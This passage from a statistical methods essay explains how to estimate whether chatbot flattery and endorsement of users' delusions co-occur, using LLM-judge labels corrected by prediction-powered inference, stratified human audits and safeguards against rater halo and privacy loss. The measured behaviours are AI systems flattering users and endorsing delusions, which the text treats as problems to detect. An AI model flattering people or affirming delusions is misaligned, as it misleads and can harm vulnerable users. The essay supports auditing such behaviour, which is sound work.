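Judging whether 0.29 is plausible requires evidence from outside the table. The residual halo of Sunkavalli's essay judges was about that high with joint prompts, though on a different kind of label, so errors might explain the association. The bottom row shows that the correlation can't be as high as 0.35 if the specificities are right.

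Some findings would pass this test. If the judge had produced the same flags with a specificity of 99.9% for both behaviours, ρ* would be about 3, which is impossible for a correlation. The judge could then have wrongly given both flags to at most 96 conversations with neither behaviour, far fewer than the excess of 284. An analyst with a very specific judge can sometimes rule out shared false positives as the sole explanation for an excess without knowing the joint matrix, provided that the estimate of specificity is reliable.

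The formula covers only one kind of error, so the analyst should also test differential errors. This is easy to do by simulation, which Gautheron and colleagues recommend as a less demanding alternative to their Bayesian model. The analyst generates artificial logs in which the two behaviours are unrelated, adds labelling errors at the assumed rates and computes the lift as in the real study. If the simulations often produce lifts as high as the published one, labelling errors alone could explain the published lift.

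## Prediction-powered inference for two behaviours at once

If people have labelled a random sample of conversations for both behaviours, the analyst doesn't have to model the judge's errors. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures how far the errors shift a result and removes that shift. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for research in which a machine-learning model can easily predict something that is hard to measure.

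The simplest case is an average. Let Y be the true value and f the model's prediction. A small sample of n items has both, and a much larger set of N items has only predictions. The estimate is:

average of f over the N items + average of (Y − f) over the n items

If the predictions are too high by 2 on average, the second term is about −2 and cancels the bias. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator". The 95% confidence interval is:

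estimate ± 1.96 × √(var(Y − f)/n + var(f)/N)

Because N is large, the width of the interval depends mostly on var(Y − f), the variance of the model's errors. A constant error therefore doesn't widen the interval, but large errors in both directions do, even if they average to zero.

The method requires that the items in both sets come from the same population and that the model be independent of the data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the intervals become too narrow if the model was trained on the data used for the estimate. An analyst who revised the judge's prompt until the judge did well on 200 human-labelled conversations therefore needs a new human-labelled set for PPI.

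### The joint rate as a single average

PPI can handle two behaviours if the analyst treats "contains both" as one label. As before, A and B are the reference labels for flattery and delusion endorsement, and A′ and B′ are the machine labels. The product A × B is 1 if a conversation contains both behaviours and 0 otherwise, so its average is the joint rate. The PPI estimate of the joint rate is:

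average of A′ × B′ over all conversations + average of (A × B − A′ × B′) over the human-labelled ones

If people label a random sample, the expected value of this estimate is:

E(A′B′) + E(AB) − E(A′B′) = E(AB)

This holds however strongly the errors are correlated, and whether or not they are differential. Conversations that wrongly get both flags raise the first average and, in expectation, lower the second by the same amount. The analyst therefore doesn't need to estimate the misclassification matrix from the previous section.

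In the example with two unrelated behaviours and some shared false positives, the judge flags 320 of the 100,000 conversations for both behaviours, so the first term is 0.0032. About 312 of those double flags are wrong, and the judge misses about 2 of the 10 conversations that contain both behaviours. The expected value of the second term is therefore −0.0031. Adding the two terms gives 0.0001, the true rate.

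Both labels must be for the same conversations, though different people can assign them. A × B can't be computed from one sample labelled for flattery and another labelled for delusion endorsement.

### Why the machine labels can make the estimate worse

An unbiased estimate can still be too imprecise to use. Suppose people label 2,000 conversations drawn at random from the 100,000. The table gives the standard error of the joint rate, also expressed as a number of conversations.

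| Method | Standard error | Per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.0002 | 22 |
| Plain PPI | 0.0013 | 126 |

The interval formula treats the two sets as separate, which slightly overstates the second figure because the 2,000 conversations are part of the 100,000. Even so, plain PPI is more than five times as imprecise as ignoring the judge. About 6 of the 2,000 conversations will have a false double flag, and each one lowers the estimate by 50 conversations per 100,000. If there are no missed cases, the estimate is 20 conversations per 100,000 with 6 false double flags in the sample and −30 with 7. The estimate is negative in about 43% of samples.

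For rare behaviours, plain PPI is more precise than human labels alone only if wrong joint labels are less common than real joint cases. This is because the variance of Y − f is roughly the share of conversations in which the joint label is wrong, and the variance of Y is roughly the share that contain both behaviours. In the example, there are 314 wrong joint labels and 10 real joint cases.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, addressed this weakness by multiplying the predictions by a tuning parameter, λ:

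λ × average of A′ × B′ over all conversations + average of (A × B − λ × A′ × B′) over the human-labelled ones

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the estimate from the human labels alone. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the analyst can choose the value that minimises the variance. In large samples, the estimate with that value is at least as precise as either of the other two.

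The best λ in the example is about 0.025, so each double flag counts as one fortieth of a case. That is also roughly the share of double flags that are correct. The gain is tiny. For rare behaviours, the reduction in variance is approximately:

share of real joint cases that get both flags × share of double flags that are correct

In the example this is 0.81 × 0.025, or 2%. Having people label 40 more conversations would do as much.

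The judge is much more useful for estimating single rates than the joint rate. About 48% of its flattery flags are correct and it catches 90% of flattery cases, so tuned PPI reduces the variance of the estimated flattery rate by 41%. A large gain for single behaviours doesn't imply a similar gain for pairs, because shared false positives make double flags far less reliable than single ones.

This difference also matters when choosing settings in ppi_py, a Python package for PPI. Its function for averages can estimate A, B and A × B together, but by default it chooses a single λ that minimises their total variance. The two single rates account for most of that total, so in the example λ would be about 0.43. The variance of the joint rate would then be more than six times as high as with human labels alone. Tuning λ separately for the joint rate avoids this increase.

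### When the sample contains no joint case

A sample of 2,000 conversations contains 0.2 joint cases on average, and 82% of such samples contain none. In those samples, the human labels alone give an estimate and a standard error of zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0. Tuning doesn't change this, because if A × B is 0 in every labelled conversation, it has no correlation with the double flags and the estimated λ is also 0. The normal interval can therefore include the true value in at most 18% of samples.

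The bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many random redraws of the data, can't solve this problem either, because no redraw can contain a joint case that the sample lacks. PPI's guarantees are for large samples, and whether a sample is large enough here depends more on the number of joint cases than on the number of labels.

An exact binomial limit better reflects the uncertainty. If none of 2,000 random conversations contains both behaviours, the 95% upper limit on the joint rate is about 3/2,000, or 150 conversations per 100,000. With both single rates at 1%, the lift is then at most 15. This rules out both the possibility that all 320 double flags are real and the lift of 37 that the previous section obtained by assuming independent errors. But it can't distinguish a lift of 1 from a lift of 10. If the lift is 1, random sampling would require about 200,000 labels to find 20 joint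 cases. That is twice as many conversations as the log contains, so the analyst would have to sample more selectively.

### From three rates to a lift or an odds ratio

For more common behaviours, PPI can give a usable interval for the lift. Suppose flattery and delusion endorsement each occur in 10% of the 100,000 conversations and together in 4%, so the true lift is 4. The judge makes errors at the same rates as before, including the shared false positives. It now gives both flags to 3,600 conversations, correctly in 90% of cases.

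The analyst first uses PPI to estimate the joint rate P_AB and the single rates P_A and P_B, all from the same human-labelled sample. The lift and the odds ratio are then:

lift = P_AB / (P_A × P_B)

odds ratio = P_AB × (1 − P_A − P_B + P_AB) / ((P_A − P_AB) × (P_B − P_AB))

The three estimates are correlated because one misjudged conversation can affect all of them, so their separate intervals can't simply be combined. The delta method, which approximates a curved function by a straight line near the estimate, accounts for this. It works better on the logarithm of the lift, which is less skewed. For each human-labelled conversation, the analyst computes:

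u = (AB − A′B′)/P_AB − (A − A′)/P_A − (B − B′)/P_B

and for every conversation in the log:

v = A′B′/P_AB − A′/P_A − B′/P_B

The squared standard error of the log lift under plain PPI is var(u)/n + var(v)/N. For the log odds ratio, only the three multipliers change. If a, b, c and d are the estimated true shares of the four cells, the multipliers are 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d for the joint term, −(1/b + 1/d) for the flattery term and −(1/c + 1/d) for the delusion term.

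With 2,000 human labels, typical results would be:

| Method | Lift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels alone | 3.7 | 3.6 to 3.8 |
| Human labels alone | 4.0 | 3.4 to 4.7 |
| Plain PPI | 4.0 | 3.6 to 4.4 |

The machine labels give the narrowest interval, but it excludes the true value. PPI is as precise as about 5,300 human labels alone would be. The joint label is wrong in 1,120 conversations, fewer than the 4,000 in which both behaviours really occur, so the simple rule correctly predicts a gain.

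The bootstrap makes the algebra unnecessary. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (Zrnic, 2024) describes a version that applies to any estimator, and ppi_py includes it. It is unclear from the package's reference whether the function accepts two labels per conversation, but the analyst can code the four combinations of labels as 0, 1, 2 and 3 and supply a function that computes the log lift from those codes. If some users contributed many conversations, the analyst should resample users rather than individual conversations.

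### Correcting only part of the association

Estimating each behaviour's rate with PPI doesn't correct the association between them, because the joint rate still contains the shared false positives. For the rare, unrelated behaviours discussed earlier, the table shows what each shortcut would give on average in very large samples.

| What the analyst corrects | Joint cases per 100,000 | Lift |
|---|---|---|
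| Nothing | 320 | 9.0 |
| The two single rates, but not the joint rate | 320 | 32 |
| Flattery only, keeping the machine label for delusion endorsement | 19 | 1.0 |
| All three rates, but with human and machine delusion labels mixed | 311 | 31 |
| All three rates | 10 | 1.0 |

Correcting only each behaviour's individual rate makes the false association much worse, because it lowers the overlap expected by chance but leaves the 320 double flags unchanged.

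The third row corresponds to a common regression in which the analyst predicts flattery from delusion endorsement, correcting the outcome but leaving the machine label as the predictor. This estimates how true flattery relates to delusion *flags*, with an interval that is valid for that relationship. The lift is right in this example because removing the errors from one label is enough to stop them coinciding with errors in the other.

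However, the shortcut would give a lift of 5.2 if the true lift were 10, because false delusion flags would still dilute the association. It also fails when the errors are differential. In the earlier example, the judge's specificity for flattery fell to 90% in conversations with delusion endorsement. Using corrected delusion endorsement as the outcome and the flattery flag as the predictor would raise the false lift in that example from 3.1 to 5.5.

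The fourth row shows a mistake in preparing the data. The analyst has human labels for delusion endorsement in 2,000 conversations and uses them there in place of the machine labels. The correction then subtracts A′ × B instead of A′ × B′. That term no longer includes the false double flags it was supposed to measure, so the correction removes almost nothing from the 320.

### Methods that allow errors in both variables

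The log odds ratio is the coefficient from a logistic regression of one behaviour on the other, so software must allow for errors in the predictor as well as the outcome. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) lists ppi_py, psps, postpi and ipd as correcting only the outcome, and the R packages pspa and dsl as correcting both. The regression functions in ppi_py accept only one version of the predictors for each conversation. This limitation doesn't affect the joint rate, because A, B and A × B are all outcomes whose averages the package can estimate.

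PPI++ finds the coefficients by minimising a loss function, from which it subtracts the loss computed with machine labels. If the predictor is free of error, the curved parts of the two losses match and the combined loss has a single lowest point. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the combined loss may not have a single lowest point when the predictor is machine-labelled, and the conditions for a valid interval then no longer hold.

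They instead correct the final result, using an older approach that they call Predict-Then-Debias:

result from machine labels in the unchecked data + (result from human labels − result from machine labels, both in the checked sample)

The "result" can be a log odds ratio or another regression coefficient, and any subset of the variables can contain errors. A tuning matrix serves as λ. Kluger and colleagues tested the method by regressing housing prices on night-time lights and road density, using satellite-based predictions of both. In each of 10,000 simulations, 1,500 of 40,000 locations had accurate measurements. Treating the predictions as accurate consistently overstated the coefficient for lights. Using only the 1,500 locations avoided the bias, but the estimates varied so much that some were further from the truth than the biased ones. Predict-Then-Debias estimates were approximately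 unbiased and varied less. Kluger and colleagues also provide bootstrap intervals for weighted, stratified and clustered samples, including samples of whole users.

Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami et al. (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed for social scientists, makes the correction in each row of the data. A model g first predicts the reference label from the machine labels and other features of the text. The analyst then replaces the label with:

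g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

R is 1 if people labelled the conversation and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability with which the analyst selected it for labelling. The corrected values can fall outside 0 to 1, but their average is unbiased. If 2% of conversations are labelled at random, each human correction counts 50 times. The probabilities may differ between conversations, as long as the analyst knows them and none is zero. When Y is A × B, the method estimates the joint rate. If g is A′ × B′ and π is the same for all conversations, the method reduces to plain PPI.

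### Getting more information from the judge

The guarantee holds for any prediction, so the analyst can look for a better one than the product of two flags. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) notes that yes-or-no predictions may contain too little information, and uses the human-labelled data to convert them into calibrated probabilities. In the example, this recalibration would turn a double flag into a probability of 2.5%. But tuning λ already achieves almost the same thing, so even perfect recalibration of the two flags would still reduce the variance by only 2%.

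A larger gain requires information that separates real double flags from false ones. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) uses the probabilities that a model gives to each possible answer instead of only its final answer. In three applications, including ratings of wines and of the politeness of texts, this produced shorter intervals than PPI++ and recalibration. Severity grades from a judge provide similar information. If only 40 of the 320 double flags had the top grade on both behaviours, and those 40 included all 8 correct ones, counting only those 40 as predicted co-occurrences would reduce the variance by about 16%.

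The analyst could also use a stronger judge to review every double flag. If it rejected 95% of the false ones and kept all the real ones, the reduction would be about 27%. The estimate would remain unbiased even if the new judge's errors were correlated with the first one's. None of this solves the problem of samples with no joint case, because the correction still depends on what people find in the 2,000 conversations.

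### Joint distributions and shifted populations

*Empirical Likelihood Meets Prediction-Powered Inference* (Wang, Wen and Zou, 2025) estimates the whole distribution instead of one average at a time. The method weights each human-labelled conversation so that the weighted sample matches the full log on the machine labels. Any quantity computed from the weighted sample, such as the lift, then uses both the human and the machine labels. The joint rate can't be negative because the weights can't be. There is also no λ to choose, and the intervals can be asymmetrical, which suits ratios such as the lift.

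The analyst can also weight the sample to match the log on the four combinations of flags. Suppose 7 of the 2,000 sampled conversations have both flags, which is 0.35% of the sample. Such conversations make up 0.32% of the log, so each of the 7 gets slightly less weight than average. The estimated joint rate is then the same as with the inverse matrix method from the previous section. If the sample contains no joint case, the estimate is 0 whatever the weights, and the interval again runs from 0 to 0.

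Another recent extension handles human labels that come from a different population than the one being studied. For example, an analyst might have labelled conversations from March but want the lift for June, when role-play has grown from 5% to 10% of conversations. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) adapts PPI to estimate a quantity for the labelled population, the unlabelled one or the two combined. It covers a broad class of estimators beyond the averages and regressions of the original method.

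For June, the analyst can give each role-play conversation from March a weight of 2 and all other March conversations a weight of about 0.95. This works only if the analyst can measure the features that shifted, and if conversations with the same features are as likely to contain both behaviours as they were in March. If users have started a new kind of role-play, the analyst can't learn from a March sample how people would label it.

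### Mistakes that the guarantee does not cover

PPI treats the human labels as the truth. In the example with rare behaviours, suppose people wrongly assign both labels to one in 2,000 of the conversations that contain neither. That is about one mistake in the whole sample, but it adds 49 conversations per 100,000 to the joint rate. The lift would average 5.4 instead of 1, however large the sample. Halo in human raters could cause such mistakes.

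*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends DSL to samples in which experts review only some of the human labels. The expert labels correct the ordinary human labels, which then correct the machine labels. In simulations and a test based on Wikipedia comments, the intervals had the intended coverage. Typical errors were 10% to 17% smaller than with the expert labels alone when the ordinary labels were informative.

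In Chew and Williams's method, experts can concentrate on conversations where two people disagreed, but every conversation in the human-labelled sample must have some chance of review. This requirement is essential for co-occurrence, because two people misled by the same emotional conversation will agree. Chew and Williams also define the truth as whatever label the experts' procedure would produce, so their method can't reveal a mistake built into that procedure.

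The correction also fails if the human-labelled sample is unrepresentative. Suppose the longest 5% of conversations contain half of the false double flags, and the analyst leaves those conversations out of the sample because they take too long to read. The correction then removes only about half of the false double flags, and PPI estimates about 160 joint cases per 100,000 instead of 10. Labelling more of the short conversations would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

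PPI also doesn't correct for overlapping definitions. In the earlier example of sycophancy and delusion endorsement, one shared act produced a lift of 9.0 even with perfect labels, and PPI would return the same 9.0. To remove the effect of the overlap, people would have to record the shared act separately in the sample, so that the analyst can exclude it from the reference labels A and B. The judge wouldn't need a new prompt, because its labels only have to predict the new reference labels, not follow the same definition. But the worse the judge's labels predict the new reference labels, the less PPI would improve on using the human labels alone.

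## Choosing which conversations humans should check

People can measure correlated errors only in conversations they have labelled for both behaviours. If one team checked the flattery labels on half the log and another checked the delusion labels on the other half, they would know the judge's error rates almost perfectly, but not how often it wrongly flags both behaviours in the same conversation.

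Checking both labels on a validation sample of ordinary size doesn't help much either. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) suggest in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* that 100 to 200 documents are usually enough to assess the quality of machine labels. In the example with two unrelated behaviours and some shared false positives, the judge wrongly gives both flags to 312 of the 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 200 contains 0.6 of these on average, and more than half of such samples contain none. The analyst therefore has to use the machine labels to choose which conversations people read.

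### Sampling by machine label

The two labels divide the log into four groups, called strata. The analyst draws a random sample from each group at a known rate. The table shows one way to divide 2,000 checks among the groups. It also shows the number of real joint cases in each group, which the analyst wouldn't know in advance.

| Machine labels | Conversations | Checked | Weight | Real joint cases in the group |
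|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flags | 320 | 320 | 1 | 8.1 |
| Flattery flag only | 1,570 | 590 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Delusion flag only | 1,570 | 590 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| No flag | 96,540 | 500 | 193 | 0.1 |

Each group's weight is its size divided by the number of its conversations that humans checked. To estimate the number of joint cases in the log, the analyst multiplies the joint cases found in each group's sample by that group's weight and adds the results. The analyst does the same for flattery and for delusion endorsement, counting each whether or not the other is present. Dividing the three totals by the number of conversations in the log gives the rates needed to calculate the lift.

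The check in the first row reveals the false association with little reading. Readers would find about 8 conversations with both behaviours among the 320 that the judge gave both flags, so nearly all of the excess overlap disappears. If the true lift were 10 and the errors were independent, the judge would give both flags to 107 conversations, and 81 of those would be real. The share of correct double flags would then be 76% instead of 2.5%. Reading a random 100 of the 320 would be enough to tell which case applies. If readers confirmed 3 of them, the 95% upper limit would be about 27 real joint cases in the whole group.

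With 2,000 checks spread at random over the log, the standard error was 22 joint cases. This design lowers it to about 5. Most of the remaining error comes from the last row, because a single joint case found among the 500 unflagged conversations would count as 193.

Lotspeich, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification*, developed a design of this kind for medical records. They tried it on 2,012 patients of an HIV clinic in Nashville that had already checked every record. They asked whether patients who had never taken antiretroviral drugs before enrolling had different odds of an AIDS-defining illness in their first year of treatment. They acted as if the clinic could check only 200 records. They chose the first 100 in equal numbers from the four groups, then calculated which groups the other 100 should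 come from to estimate the odds ratio most precisely.

The variance was 86% smaller than with a simple random sample, but only 14% smaller than when all 200 came in roughly equal numbers from the four groups. Most of the reduction therefore came from dividing the records by both labels, and the calculation added little. Checking both variables for the same patients can also reveal correlated errors. In the clinic's full check, both variables were wrong for 19 patients, compared with about 13 expected from independent errors at the same overall rates.

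A chat log is a harder case because 97% of its conversations have no flag, whereas patients with neither recorded condition made up a quarter of the clinic's records.

### Letting the judge's confidence set the sample sizes

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how best to use a judge's scores when people can label only some of a model's answers. It used datasets with complete human labels and revealed only the labels each method requested. One simple method that did well sorts the answers into ten bins by score, samples each bin in proportion to its size and takes a weighted average of the human labels. Adding even the best possible linear correction of the kind used in PPI reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

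In the four-group audit, a correction based on the double flags would add nothing, because every conversation in a group has the same flags. The judge's average in a sample from a group therefore equals its average in the whole group.

Liu and colleagues found larger effects, both good and bad, from changing how many human checks each bin received. They used Neyman allocation, the classical rule, which makes the number of checks proportional to the bin's size times the standard deviation of its human labels. Since that standard deviation isn't known beforehand, they estimated it from the judge's confidence. Across 19 question-answering systems, the change in mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge's confidence was close to 100% for the answers in its top bin, so the rule cut that bin from 25 checks to 5, even though people accepted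 only 77% of those answers.

It is easy to make the same mistake with the unflagged group. The judge saw neither behaviour there, so a rule based on its confidence would assign the group hardly any checks. In the example, Neyman allocation with the true figures would assign it about 950 of the 2,000 checks, because each joint case found there carries such a large weight that even an expected tenth of a case matters. If the allocation were based on a pilot sample with no joint cases in that group, the group would get no checks.

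Active inference, which Zrnic and Candès proposed in 2024, chooses individual items according to the model's uncertainty. Liu and colleagues tested a later version designed to tolerate unreliable uncertainty estimates. It beat uniform sampling within its own procedure on 18 of the 19 systems, but beat the simple ten-bin method on only 4. For a first audit, fixing the number of conversations sampled from each group is safer, with a generous minimum for conversations that have no flag.

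### What 500 clean checks leave open

If a sample of n conversations contains no joint case, the 95% upper limit on the share of joint cases is about 3/n (the rule of three). So if humans check 500 unflagged conversations and find no joint case, the share in the unflagged group could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 579 conversations. Adding those to the 10 or so joint cases from the other groups would give a lift of about 27.

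Lowering the limit to 10 conversations would take about 29,000 checks by the same rule. An exact calculation, which accounts for checking each conversation at most once, gives about 25,000.

Lawyers have the same problem when they search large collections for documents relevant to a case. They estimate "elusion", the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, by checking a sample of them. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399, which give a 2% margin of error with 95% confidence. In the example, 2% is 1,931 conversations. Even if none of the 2,399 checks found a joint case, there could still be up to 121 by the rule of three. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately samples can measure recall, the share of relevant documents that a search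 has found.

An analyst who accepts this limit can still conclude that the judge's overlaps are no evidence of an association, which is weaker than showing that the behaviours are unrelated. A real association is easier to confirm. In the example with a true lift of 10, the three flagged groups contain about 99 joint cases. Suppose the unflagged group also contained 578 cases of flattery and 578 of delusion endorsement, the most that 500 clean checks would allow, with no conversation showing both. The lift would still be about 4.5.

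If the judge returns graded scores, people can also read the unflagged conversations that scored closest to the threshold. This helps find missed cases but does little to show that none remain. After people read the 2,000 highest-scoring conversations, 94,540 are left, and 500 clean random checks among those give an upper limit of 567 missed cases, compared with 579 without the extra reading. Some missed cases may also have very low scores because the judge misinterpreted the conversation.

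A second, differently built detector can find cases that the first one scored low, and the overlap between the two gives an estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose that in another log the first detector finds 60 real joint cases, the second finds 50, and 40 are the same. The second detector found two thirds of the first one's cases. If it also finds two thirds of all cases, there are 50 / (2/3), or 75, in total. The two detectors together found 70, so both missed an estimated 5. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related method to estimate how many relevant documents a literature review has not yet found. The estimate is reliable only if the two detectors miss cases independently. If another 50 joint cases were too subtle for either detector, the estimate would still be 75, but the true total would be 125. Models often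 repeat each other's mistakes, so it is best to treat such an estimate as a minimum.

Another approach starts from confirmed cases of one behaviour, which avoids the unflagged group. People read all 1,890 conversations with a flattery flag and confirm flattery in about 900. About 9 of those (1%) also contain delusion endorsement, the same rate as in the whole log. If the overall rate is known, the 95% interval for the lift is about 0.5 to 1.9. This approach takes about as much work as the four-group audit and rules out a lift of 9, but it assumes that the judge misses flattery equally often with and without delusion endorsement. People can partly test that assumption with the second detector. If delusion endorsement is much more common in the flattery cases that only the second detector found, the assumption is probably wrong.

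### Halo in human readers

All of these calculations assume that the human labels are correct. Cheng and colleagues distinguish between how often a model agrees with people and how often it is right, and only agreement can be observed. They found that experts agreed with one another more than crowdworkers did, by 0.1 to 0.4 on the agreement scale. Higher agreement suggests fewer careless mistakes, but it can't rule out mistakes that all the experts make.

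When one reader labels both behaviours at once, their judgement of one can also influence their judgement of the other, which is known as the halo effect. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, paid crowdworkers to rate 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In some tasks workers rated one criterion, and in others they rated all five. When they rated all five together, the variance of their ratings across criteria fell from 0.538 to 0.338 for reviews and from 0.558 to 0.404 for profiles.

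The halo effect probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Workers also gave fewer extreme ratings when they rated everything together, and the variance across texts fell by 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles. But the variance across criteria fell by more, 37% for reviews and 28% for profiles, as expected from a halo effect.

Training raters doesn't remove the problem. In Sunkavalli's audit, the human scores for the Brazilian practice essays also had a residual halo of .48, close to that of the most halo-prone judge. The essay collection doesn't record who gave each score, so it is impossible to tell how much of this halo comes from individual raters.

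The layout of the task also affects the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language.

| Version of the task | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
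| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

People marked the fewest tweets for either behaviour when both questions were on one screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common layout in practice. But when people looked for the behaviours in separate passes, they marked less offensive language if they looked for it second, possibly because of fatigue. These rates are for single labels, so they don't show which layout measures overlap most accurately, but they are a good reason to vary which behaviour comes first.

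### When readers and the judge make the same mistake

Human errors distort the audit most when they occur on the conversations that misled the judge. If readers accept one in ten of the 312 false double flags, the audit gives a lift of 3.9 instead of 1. If they accept a third, it gives 9.4, which is higher than the 9.0 from the machine labels alone, so the human check would appear to confirm the false finding.

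Seeing the machine's answer makes such mistakes more likely. Kern and colleagues warn that people who review suggested labels may rely on them too much. Yang and colleagues derive conditions under which asking for a new label can still help reveal a mistake when shared bias makes further approvals of the existing label worthless. Auditors should therefore label each conversation without seeing its flags. The analyst should also shuffle the four groups together, because auditors who receive only double-flagged conversations will soon guess what the judge decided.

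Different people should label the two behaviours. If there are too few readers, the same person can label both in sessions some weeks apart, with half of the readers starting with each behaviour. Separating the labels stops a reader's first label from influencing the second, but a delusional conversation may still make ordinary politeness look like flattery to a reader asked only about flattery. Such mistakes are easier to spot if readers quote the passage that justifies each label. It also helps if readers don't know which association the researchers hope to find. Cheng and colleagues point out that researchers who label their own data may unconsciously favour their hypotheses, and recommend independent research assistants.

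Two people should label each behaviour so that the analyst can see how often they disagree. A third person can resolve the disagreements, but should also review some conversations where the first two agreed.

### The cost of careful reading

Labelling each criterion separately costs more. Ito and Kashima paid $0.05 for a task with all five criteria and $0.02 for a task with one, so five separate ratings cost $0.10 per text, twice as much. The difference is larger for long conversations, because each new reader has to read the whole text.

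Suppose one reading takes five minutes. If one person labels both behaviours in each of the 2,000 conversations, the audit takes about 170 hours. If different people label the two behaviours, and two people label each one, every conversation needs four readings and the audit takes about 670 hours.

A reasonable compromise is to give each of the 320 conversations with both flags four readings and each of the others two, one per behaviour. This takes about 390 hours. Any apparent joint case in the unflagged sample should also get two more readings, because a single mistake there adds 193 conversations to the estimate. An analyst who only wants to know whether the reported overlap is real can start with the 320, which take about 110 hours, and may not need the rest.

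I would not save money by dropping the separate readers for the double-flagged group.

A halo effect there would recreate the association the audit is supposed to test, and those conversations take up only a quarter of the hours in the compromise.

### Privacy limits

Users tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and crimes, and many don't expect a stranger to read what they write. European data protection law also requires companies to use no more personal data than they need for a given purpose. Both are reasons against the 29,000 checks, which would require people to read nearly a third of the unflagged conversations, looking for something that probably isn't there. Reading 320 conversations that a judge has flagged twice is much easier to justify.

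Some privacy safeguards make the labels less accurate. Removing names rarely does this, but removing the details of a user's belief can make it impossible to tell whether the belief is a delusion. Showing readers only the passages that the judge selected exposes less of the conversation, but readers may then repeat the judge's mistakes because they lack the context that might correct them. If two different people label each of the two behaviours, four strangers see each conversation. Having the same two people label both behaviours in separate sessions halves that number, but they may remember their first answer.

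Conversations that reviewers aren't allowed to read also widen the range of possible results. Suppose a fifth of users have refused human review, making 64 of the 320 double-flagged conversations unavailable. The analyst can give the other 256 a weight of 1.25, but this assumes that the two sets are alike, and users in distress may be more likely to refuse. If all 64 were real joint cases, the lift would be above 6 instead of 1. When users donate their logs, as participants did in the study by Moore and colleagues, reviewers have full access, but donors are not a random sample of users. An audit should therefore report how many conversations in each of the four groups were unavailable, so others can calculate how much those conversations could change the result.
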